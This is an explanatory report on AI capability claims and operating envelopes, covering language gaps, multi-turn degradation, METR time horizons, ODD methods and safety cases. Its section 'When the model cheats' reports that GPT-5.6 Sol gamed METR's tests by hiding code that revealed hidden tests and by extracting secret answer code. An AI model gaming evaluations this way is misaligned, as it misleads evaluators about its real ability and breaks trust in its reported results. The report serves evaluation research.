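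A pass meant safe behaviour, such as refusing to commit fraud, so these rates don't measure capability. Safety and capability are hard to separate, though, because an agent also failed if it couldn't use the tools on a harmless task, which happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. The AI judges disagreed with the human annotators most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An AI judge that nobody has checked in those languages could therefore create a gap between languages or hide one.

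An attacker can choose the language, so a developer who tests refusals only in officially supported languages could miss those where the safeguards are weakest.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The newer models are better in every group of languages but show little sign of closing the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. In Alibaba's results for two successive versions of its own model, Qwen 3.7 Max scored 45.8% in high-resource languages and 40.1% in low-resource ones, and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 51.2% and 44.7%. The gap grew from 5.7 to 6.5 points, and in both versions the low-resource score was about 87% of the high-resource score.

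Making a model larger has a more ambiguous effect. Caciolai and colleagues ran four sizes of Qwen 3.5 and found that the gap between English and the other languages grew from 8.1 percentage points for the smallest to 12.7 for the largest. They conclude that scale doesn't close the gap. But the English score also rose, from about 18% to 32%, so the average score in the other languages went from roughly 55% of the English score to 60%. An operator counting complaints would care about the gap in points, which is the number of extra failures per hundred tasks in other languages.

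Training on the right material may help more than model size. *LoWAgent* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, reports that further training on a small subset of its tasks substantially improved open models, with larger gains in low-resource languages than in English. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or any later OpenAI model, so the gap between English and low-resource languages could be smaller in the latest models.

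### Requests that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user explains a task gradually. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards" that together contain the same information. In one example, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Given all of this at once, a model can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the sharded version, the model first receives only the question, then one fact per message. If it answers before the user mentions the melting, its answer will be three hours.

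The researchers compared three conditions:

- **Full:** the model gets the original instruction in one message.
- **Concat:** the model gets all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- **Sharded:** another model plays the user and reveals at most one shard per message.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports tests of 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task, including programming, maths and summarising. Each instruction was given in three ways: whole in one message (full), split into pieces but sent in one message (concat), and split into pieces sent over several turns (sharded). Each model ran each instruction ten times in each condition. Performance in the concat condition averaged 95.1% of that in the full condition. In the sharded condition it averaged 39% lower than in the full condition, and every model did worse on every task. The wording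 was almost the same in the concat and sharded conditions, so the loss comes mostly from the gradual delivery.

Laban and colleagues split the loss into a fall in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over the ten runs of an instruction, and unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. From full to sharded instructions, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical sharded instruction, a good run scored about 50 points more than a bad one. As with Opus in other languages, the models could often still do the task, but not reliably. The researchers found that models tend to answer too early, guess at missing details and then stick to their wrong answers.

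Repeating the information helps somewhat. GPT-4o scored 93.0% on four of the tasks in the full condition and 59.1% in the sharded one. The sharded score rose to 76.6% when the simulated user restated everything in a final message. A customer who suspects that the conversation has gone wrong can do the same, but a company can't know in advance which message will be the last.

Later work mostly supports the finding, though the loss seems to have shrunk a little. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment on newer models and found a drop of 33% instead of 39%, with some models losing only 10–20% on Python programming. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31% on maths problems, then trained the models to recover 75–100% of the gap, though the smallest model became somewhat worse at ordinary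 single messages. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-message performance. The loss is therefore avoidable, and a claim about one model's behaviour in conversation can't be applied to another.

In the most recent test, *ToolTurns* (November 2026), a user makes an initial request and then further requests that depend on what came before. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the initial request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. GPT-5.4 mini lost only 2.1 points, but it started at 57.6%, so its smaller loss doesn't make it the better choice for conversations. *ToolTurns* warns that its AI judge didn't see the tool results from earlier requests and might have marked correct reuse of information as unsupported. GPT-OSS ended 56.1% of its dialogues by answering in plain text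 instead of calling the tool that closes a task, so part of its decline reflects the test's rules.

### Rewording, long conversations and clutter

The concat condition also tests rewording, since its bulleted list has the same content as the original instruction. The smallest models lost between 8% and 14% of their performance from this change, while the best lost almost nothing on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average in the concat condition was 100.4% of its average in the full condition, but its score fell from 93.9% to 81.5% on database queries and rose from 45.6% to 53.3% on describing tables of data. Someone who only queries databases would therefore see a considerable loss from rewording, even though the model's average barely changed. These models are from 2025, and the newest ones may be less sensitive to rewording.

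*MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether seven models could still use evidence from earlier in a conversation, both when the record had become very long and after the harness had compacted it. GPT-5 succeeded at every stage on 76 of 100 items. The open models degraded by 43% to 100%. The paper concludes that very long records and compacted ones cause distinct kinds of failure. A model might therefore do badly just before compaction and recover afterwards, or the reverse.

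There is less evidence about clutter, meaning irrelevant material that gets in an agent's way. *LoWAgent* found that cookie notices and advertising pop-ups can substantially degrade web agents' performance, and that an agent's score on clean pages poorly predicts how well it handles them. GAIA2 includes a set of tasks with noise, but Caciolai and colleagues left it out of their multilingual version, so their results can't show how an agent handles a cluttered phone in Hindi.

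### Which conditions fit in an envelope

ISO's driving standard can set a limit on rain because rain has a unit. Some of the conditions in this section have one too, but others don't. Here is how the supplier of the invented billing assistant might write them:

| Condition | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's language | List | English, Polish, Urdu or Welsh, with replies in the same language |
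| Language of the tools | List | All tool descriptions in English |
| Length of the conversation | Number | Up to 30,000 tokens, with no compaction |
| Completeness of the request | Rule | The first message gives the account number and the billing period |
| Wording | Examples | 200 real questions, each in five versions |
| Clutter | Partial list and examples | Email signatures, forwarded messages, copied web pages |

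A numerical limit is good if someone can measure the quantity during use and performance is acceptable everywhere below the limit. Conversation length in tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, is easy to measure. But performance can be acceptable everywhere below a token limit only if the supplier also keeps constant how the harness handles long conversations. Otherwise, the model might receive a full 25,000-token conversation one day and a summary of it the next.

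A limit on the number of messages would be misleading, because what matters is whether the customer gives all the necessary information at the start. When Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into one to eight pieces, the performance of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini already dropped with two pieces, and splitting further made little difference. A limit of five messages would therefore still allow most of the drop. The supplier can require customers to give all the information at the start, but software can't always tell when a customer has broken that rule. For example, an assistant with no record of a second meter can't detect that the customer forgot to mention it.

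A list of languages is easy to check but can be too coarse. The Canadian institute that prepared the Cantonese prompts for the second joint exercise had to specify the Hong Kong dialect in traditional characters, because Cantonese has no standard written form. A supplier that lists Polish may not need that detail, but would still have to decide how to treat sentences that mix Polish and English.

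Nobody has a scale for how unusual a phrasing is, so a supplier can only show which phrasings it tested, and a customer will eventually write something unlike any of them. Under a permissive default, in ASAM's sense, the claim would cover every new phrasing that doesn't resemble a known failure. A restrictive default would be safer in theory but almost useless here, because customers can't be expected to compare their question with a list before asking it.

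### Conditions that make each other worse

When an envelope lists each condition separately, readers may underestimate the effect of combining them. If Urdu lowers a score by 5 points and long conversations lower it by 5, readers might expect a long conversation in Urdu to lower it by about 10. The actual drop is sometimes larger, because one condition uses up the margin that made the other harmless.

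Text in a low-resource language usually takes more tokens than the same text in English. Kuang and colleagues found that on one group of tasks, agents processed 1.69 to 2.06 times as many input tokens in low-resource languages as in English, although the conversations had about the same number of turns. Suppose a job takes 80,000 tokens in English and the model can hold 131,000. If the same job takes twice as many tokens in Telugu, it needs 160,000 and fails because it no longer fits. An English test at the 131,000 limit would show no loss, and a Telugu test with a larger limit would show only the ordinary language gap, so neither result would predict this failure.

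In the OmnilingualGAIA2 tests, Caciolai and colleagues first ran the open-weight models with a limit of 131,000 tokens, and the record exceeded that limit in up to 20% of runs in Mandarin, 34% in Japanese and 44% in Hindi. They then rescored the runs that had failed for this reason, using the largest limit each model allows. The published scores therefore depend on a higher limit than the default, and a company that kept the default might see a much larger gap in Hindi.

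Other combinations are less predictable. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8.6 points outside English on search tasks but 14.0 on ambiguous requests, which suggests that working in another language made the ambiguity harder to handle. Opus 4.7 lost about 12 points on both. In *SEATauBench*, the second, third and fourth added languages lowered performance much less than the first, so adding up the losses would have overestimated the total.

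If a supplier knows that two conditions interact, it can combine them into one limit, just as ISO allows a top speed that depends on rain. For example, it might allow 131,000 tokens in English and 65,000 in Telugu. It could also avoid tokens and say that the assistant handles up to twelve attached bills in any supported language, provided the supplier has tested twelve bills in the language that uses the most tokens.

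## Task length and reliability

A token limit restricts how much a model has to read, but two jobs with the same amount of text can take very different amounts of work. The size of a job can also be measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. In March 2025, the research non-profit METR used this idea to create a measure of AI capability called the time horizon. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours.

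In a two-hour time horizon, the two hours are how long the task takes people, and they indicate only how hard it is. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

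1. METR collects tasks that software can mark. The original suite had 170, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One takes three seconds (picking the shell script from a list of four files), and another takes eight hours (making a tool that tests share trades run about 30 times faster).
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one, two and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no usable human times, it relies on estimates.
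3. The AI agent attempts each task about eight times (six in later tests), and each run counts as a success or a failure.
4. A statistical fit finds the curve that best relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

The curve has the formula

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 50%. Because of the logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

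Here is a small fit with invented data. An agent makes ten attempts at each of four lengths of task:

| Human time | Successes out of 10 | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 68% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 32% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 9% |

The best fit has *h* = 2 hours and β = 0.76, with logarithms to base 2. None of the tasks took two hours, so the 50% horizon comes entirely from the fitted curve. The 80% horizon is about 34 minutes, because σ equals 0.8 when the expression inside it is 1.39, and that happens when the task is 1.39 ÷ 0.76, or about 1.8, doublings shorter than two hours.

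In METR's actual fit, groups of similar tasks could dominate the result, so Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one over the square root of the size of its group. Nine similar tasks then count as much as three unrelated ones.

### Half the time or four times in five

On the original suite, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. Both figures come from the same runs, and both are correct answers to how long a task the model can handle. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were generally four to six times as long as 80% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly eleven.

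Those two points are enough to work out the whole curve. Its β is 0.41, so Opus's success falls more slowly with length than the invented agent's:

| Human time | Invented agent | Claude Opus 4.5 (calculated from its two horizons) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 68% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 32% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 9% | 33% |

Opus has the longer 50% horizon (4 hours 49 minutes against 2 hours), but the invented agent has the longer 80% horizon (34 minutes against 27). A buyer with many 15-minute jobs is better off with the invented agent, even though its 50% horizon is less than half as long.

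Real models may not differ in this way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares METR's original method with a version that gives every model the same β. On 11 of 12 measures, the shared-β version was better at predicting results left out of the fit. With a shared β the curves never cross, so whichever model leads at 50% also leads at 80%. The unusual gap for Opus 4.5 may therefore be partly noise.

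A 50% success rate also doesn't show how an agent's failures are spread across tasks, which affects how much retrying helps. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed third, three attempts would produce at least one success on 62.5% of the tasks, compared with 87.5% if it had a 50% chance on every task.

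### The objection to a 50% bar

The obvious objection to the 50% horizon is that few employers would call someone capable of a job they fail half the time, and critics of METR's chart have made versions of it. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care put into the tasks but objects to rating a system by how long humans take on the problems it gets 50% correct. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that the horizons are much shorter at 80%, and thinks that people could read too much into even those.

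METR's main reply is that it can't measure horizons well at much higher success rates. METR explains on its results page that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and time. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. If 2% of the tasks have a bug that rejects every correct answer, a perfect agent scores 98% and has no 99% horizon, while its 50% horizon barely changes.

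The curve is steepest at a 50% success rate, so a small error in the measured rate shifts the estimated task length least there. If the slope β is known and all the tasks are near the right length, finding the 80% point with the same precision takes about 1.6 times as many runs as finding the 50% point, and finding the 99% point takes about 25 times as many. Precision is therefore a strong reason to report the 50% point instead of the 99% point, but a weak reason to report it instead of the 80% point, which is presumably why METR publishes both the 50% and 80% figures.

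METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, and the evidence so far supports this for 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, and the 80% horizon every 204 days. Customers can use the trend to estimate how fast a model's successors will probably improve, but it is little help in judging whether the current model is dependable. If Opus 4.5's curve held at very high success rates, its horizon would be about two minutes at 95% success and seven seconds at 99%. Those figures are unreliable because small errors in β change them enormously, but they show how far a claim of "nearly five hours" can be from dependable performance.

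People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks in METR's original suite, which makes the 50% bar look less odd. Some may have given up early, so this isn't a clean measure of human reliability. METR takes task lengths from successful attempts only, so "a two-hour task" means one that takes people two hours when they succeed.

A company that needs dependable performance can often measure it directly. The invented billing assistant, for example, answers short questions, and its supplier has thousands of them to test it on. If the assistant answers 59 randomly chosen questions without an error, the supplier can be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 95% of the time on questions like those. This test doesn't require a curve, and its result applies to the supplier's own tasks.

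### The same model on two suites

In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228, fixed or removed some faulty ones, and moved to different testing software. It then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. These are some of the results at 50% success:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
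| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |

The models were the same in both columns. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the software. The new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error, but those margins were very wide. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval on the old suite ran from 110 minutes to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours).

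Progress also looked faster, since older models moved down and newer ones moved up. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and admits it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Someone who compares a GPT-5 figure from 2025 with another model's figure from 2026 could therefore mistake a change of suite for a difference between models.

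Changes to the calculation can have a similar effect. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fit. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

The newest models caused a more serious problem because they could do nearly every task in the suite. A fit needs both successes and failures to locate the point where an agent starts to fail. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the times for the rest. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

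Even in the middle of the range, equal steps on the chart may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI models and compared this with the human times. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models, but outside that interval, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

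### When the model cheats

Of METR's results, the one for GPT-5.6 Sol depends most clearly on scoring. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and on another it extracted secret source code that described the expected answer.

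METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating runs might seem the fairest choice, but Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that would have located its horizon, so this removes the most useful data. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, but METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

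The standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for a customer, who has no use for a program that passes its tests by a trick. But it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The highest figure is closer to what a company would see if it relied only on automatic tests. METR believes that the wording of the prompt and the task can affect how often a model cheats, so the measured horizon may also depend on the instructions.

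### Partial credit and full completion

A test can give partial credit. Some tasks in METR's suite have graded scores, such as how well a trained model performs, but Kwa and colleagues convert each score to pass or fail. For the eight-hour machine learning tasks, the pass mark is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

Scores on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents operate a computer, can mislead when they don't follow the same scoring rule. The paper that introduced the test reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that figure counts partial credit, so a chart showing both could wrongly suggest that Astra is more than three times as good.

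Suppose a test has ten tasks with ten steps each. An agent that completes eight steps of every task gets 80% for partial credit and 0% for full completion. Another that finishes two tasks and never starts the others gets 20% on both measures. Converting one measure into the other requires the results for each task. The gap between 20.6% and 72.6% therefore combines a difference between models with a difference in scoring, and the two totals alone are not enough to separate them.

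Either measure may suit a particular customer. Completing eight steps out of ten is valuable if a person can easily do the last two, as with filling in a long form, but stopping partway may be worse than doing nothing if the agent has moved only half of a company's files to a new folder.

### Other kinds of work

METR doesn't claim that its horizons apply to all work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons for other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer, though the data are often less robust than for the software tasks. It finds similar exponential trends but different horizons. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, which would mean minutes for one kind of work and weeks for another.

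The time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions simple spatial reasoning, which is quick for people but difficult for AI, and other tasks that AI can do quickly but would take people extremely long. Estimating a time horizon also assumes that success rates fall as tasks get longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index, so a time horizon would not be meaningful for those freelance projects.

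Even within software, the horizon depends on whose time METR measures. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If that ratio held generally, an agent with a five-hour horizon in contractors' time would have a horizon of 17 minutes to an hour in maintainers' time. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

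Real work is also less tidy than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. Performance on both improved at a similar rate, so the trend may apply to real work better than the horizon itself does. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own suite in the same period. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the time estimates for the easier bugs were too short.

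METR reports that agents perform substantially worse under holistic scoring, in which people judge the work as a whole, than when software scores it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the fixes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. If the same were true of METR's tasks, an agent working at its 50% horizon would produce acceptable work only about a quarter of the time.

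In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that time horizons for real research work are much shorter than the forecasts suggest. He also says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The forecasts he criticises include horizons that others extrapolated from Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so his evidence is stronger against those extrapolations than against METR's own measurements.

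On 20 November 2026, METR published a new round of tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examine abilities that could speed up AI research, and write in the title that these are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

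In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A time horizon in hours doesn't seem to describe the first result, because a model that never succeeds at any task length has no length at which it succeeds half the time.

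## Writing and checking an envelope for an AI system

How well an AI system works depends on the language, tools, budget and task length, and these all affect users at once. To make an accurate claim, a developer therefore has to state the limits on them together, in a form that testers can check and the system can monitor while it works. Most methods for doing this come from work on cars, trains and aircraft, but one early proposal addresses general-purpose AI models directly.

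### Khlaaf's five categories

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf wrote the proposal for the security company Trail of Bits. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complains that most audits examine an AI system's general properties without considering where people will use it. Models such as GPT-3 have so many possible uses, each with its own risks, that nobody can assess their safety in general. She therefore extends the ODD from driving to other AI systems and gives it five categories:

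| Category | What an assessor records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Health, law, finance, infrastructure |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people who never touch the system | End users, data labellers, people whose data trained the model, human supervisors |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise | Training data, source code, user interface, monitoring |
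| Protected characteristics | Groups that may suffer more of the harm | Race, disability, language, religion |
| Assets | Things that an organisation has to protect | Computing, data, tools, staff, money |

Khlaaf argues by analogy with aviation for a separate risk assessment for each application. Regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and no standard assessment exists for vehicles in general. She thinks it would be similarly unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes can assess that use without waiting for such an evaluation.

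The aircraft analogy works better for the hospital than for the model's developer. An aircraft's design largely determines what anyone can do with it, but a model that summarises notes will also suggest a dose if a nurse asks, unless something stops it. The hospital can add software that blocks such requests, but the developer may have thousands of customers and no complete list of what they use the model for.

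Khlaaf uses the five categories as columns in a table of hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. An assessor picks an application, works through the combinations of categories and writes down what could go wrong. In one of her examples, developers train a skin-cancer classifier on too few images of darker skin. The application is health, the vector is the training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. The assessor rates the hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable, on a scale that originated in a US military standard. The team then changes the system, perhaps by collecting more images, and rates the hazard again. It repeats this until it has removed every unacceptable risk.

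The "probable" in that rating is a judgment. Khlaaf writes that estimating how often AI systems fail is an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

Khlaaf also insists that safety is different from doing the job well, since a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt people. Her categories are therefore good for finding harms, but they leave out much of what a capability claim needs:

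| Part of a capability claim | Place in Khlaaf's taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Task family | Application, but only by broad field ("law", not "checking leases") |
| Languages | A protected characteristic, and so a possible source of discrimination |
| Tools and budget | Assets to protect, with no limits on how much the system may use |
| Task length | None |
| Success criterion and reliability threshold | None |

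An organisation could add the missing parts to Khlaaf's taxonomy, since she encourages further categories. Her taxonomy also includes the user, whom the eight-part claim for the billing assistant left out. DALL-E 2's rating depended on who wrote the prompts, so a capability claim should specify the users.

In 2020, Lance Eliot, who writes about AI and law, had already borrowed from the driving levels for his scale of legal reasoning software. At his Level 4, the software works autonomously only within particular areas of law. Software for parking appeals and software for company mergers could therefore be at the same level, like the campus shuttle and the freeway feature.

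### Deriving an envelope from data

Khlaaf expects people to fill in the categories by hand. This is difficult when conditions interact, because an expert may know the acceptable range of each condition without knowing which combinations are acceptable. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive an ODD from records of past operation instead. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the conditions at one moment, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed. The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, proceed as follows:

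1. They sort the records into those inside the intended ODD and those outside it, and set aside some of the inside records for step 6.
2. They merge inside records that are closer together than the recording equipment can resolve.
3. They put a bell-shaped bump with a height of 1 on each remaining inside record. The bumps are wide where records are close together and narrow around isolated records.
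4. They combine the bumps into a score between 0 and 1 for any new point, 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, where each *a* is the height of one bump at that point. Heights of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
5. If a known outside record scores too high, they shrink the bump that contributes most, and repeat this until the score falls below a fixed ceiling.
6. They use the records from step 1 to choose the score that counts as inside, so that the method wrongly excludes only a chosen share of valid points, such as 10%.

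The researchers tested the method on two parts of a planned collision-avoidance system for aircraft, where they already knew the correct ODD. With a 10% allowance, more than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the ODD were correctly placed. But it recognised only 59% of the valid test points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recorded data didn't cover much of the valid range. For an aircraft, excluding valid conditions is better than including invalid ones, although an airline would find the resulting ODD very restrictive.

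Records from outside the ODD help considerably. When the researchers declared one region of the vertical system off limits, the smallest convex shape around the remaining data included 54.7% of test points from that region. The new method included 4.2%, and 0.55% after the researchers gave it points from that region labeled as outside the ODD.

Christensen and colleagues warn that the resulting ODD reflects where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. If pilots often flew in dangerous conditions, the ODD would include those conditions. An envelope based on a coding agent's logs would likewise describe what programmers asked for, unless the developer kept only the successful runs. The method also works only with conditions that a developer can express as numbers, such as conversation length or the number of files in a project, which rules out most differences in wording.

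### Adding probabilities

Testers can't tell from a boundary how often each condition inside it occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, adds this information, using driverless trains as his main example. He lists the things a train may encounter, divides their properties into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind, and gives each class a probability. The modeller gives the probabilities for each property separately and describes the important dependencies, such as fewer pedestrians on rainy days, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

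Wiesbrock's example is a program that tells dogs from cats. Its score depends on the mix of pictures, just as the billing assistant's depended on the mix of languages. The program correctly recognises 85% of dogs and 95% of cats, so a tester who uses 100 pictures of dogs and 900 of cats reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 900 of dogs and 100 of cats reports 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on random pictures of the two animals there would be 90.7%.

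Either tester could have reached 90.7% by reweighting the results, but with less precision. After reweighting, the tester with only 100 dogs would have a margin of error of about 3.1 points, compared with 1.8 points for 1,000 pictures in the right proportions. That tester's 1,000 pictures therefore give only as much precision as about 335 representative ones. Reweighting also can't help with a condition that nobody tested.

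Wiesbrock recommends that testers keep dividing the conditions until the system fails about equally often throughout each class. He admits that hardly anybody can do this systematically, but his experiments suggest that a rough statistical model is still much better than ignoring how often each class occurs. For a coding agent, these frequencies will probably change after release, because programmers who trust the agent may start giving it harder jobs.

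### Small domains and rated demands

Another way to deal with complexity is to split an ODD into many small ones, often called micro ODDs. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend relying on AI components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler components as guards. Some guards need AI themselves, for instance to recognise other vehicles, and the paper lists micro ODDs among the ways to limit the trust such a guard requires. In a coding agent, one small component might only decide whether a change affects payment code. Its developer can test that decision far more thoroughly than the whole agent. But something still has to determine which micro ODD applies at any moment, and a mistake there undermines the tests.

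The methods so far describe the conditions around a system, but an evaluator can also describe what a task requires of whoever does it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge, and used an automatic procedure to rate questions from 63 tasks. The resulting set of annotated questions is called ADeLe. By comparing the ratings with the answers of 15 language models, the researchers profiled each model's abilities and predicted whether it would answer a new question correctly. The predictions were more accurate than those of the baseline methods, especially for unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. Burden and colleagues used a similar approach for the Joint Research Centre.

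Suppose a model can usually handle reasoning up to level 3 and specialist knowledge up to level 4. A question that demands level 3 in both should be manageable, but one that demands level 5 in reasoning and level 1 in knowledge probably isn't, although both questions average level 3. The developer could state the envelope as "reasoning up to level 3, knowledge up to level 4", which would also cover tasks nobody had thought of.

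This is attractive for general-purpose models, whose developers can't list every task. However, the study tested models on benchmark questions, so it is weak evidence about an agent that edits files for an hour. If the agent fails because it lacks a tool or runs out of money, the demand ratings won't help explain why. The system would also need to rate each request before starting, and a wrong rating could let it accept a task it can't do.

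### Claims with conditions attached

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers who write safety cases already put conditions into their claims. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Defense Department's principles for AI, the main claim begins "While operating within its defined scope".

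*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of conditional claim. A constrained claim states only the limits, for example that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. An envelope-constrained claim adds that the system will detect when it is outside its limits and then move to a safe state, such as stopping or handing over to a person. This requires much more evidence, because the developer must test the detection as well as the performance.

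Few developers seem to provide that evidence. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that conditional claims were the most common, although their classification lists somewhat more studies under claims without stated constraints. At most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release. Lee and colleagues also found that many authors call a system "no worse" than an existing one without establishing how safe the existing one is.

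### An envelope for a coding agent

Suppose that a company sells an agent that changes existing software. (The company and all the figures are invented.) Its complete claim might look like this:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| System and harness | Model M, version 4.1, in the company's own harness, version 2.3, with compaction on |
| Users | Programmers who know the project and can review a code change |
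| Task family | 20 listed types of change, such as fixing a reported bug, adding tests or upgrading a library |
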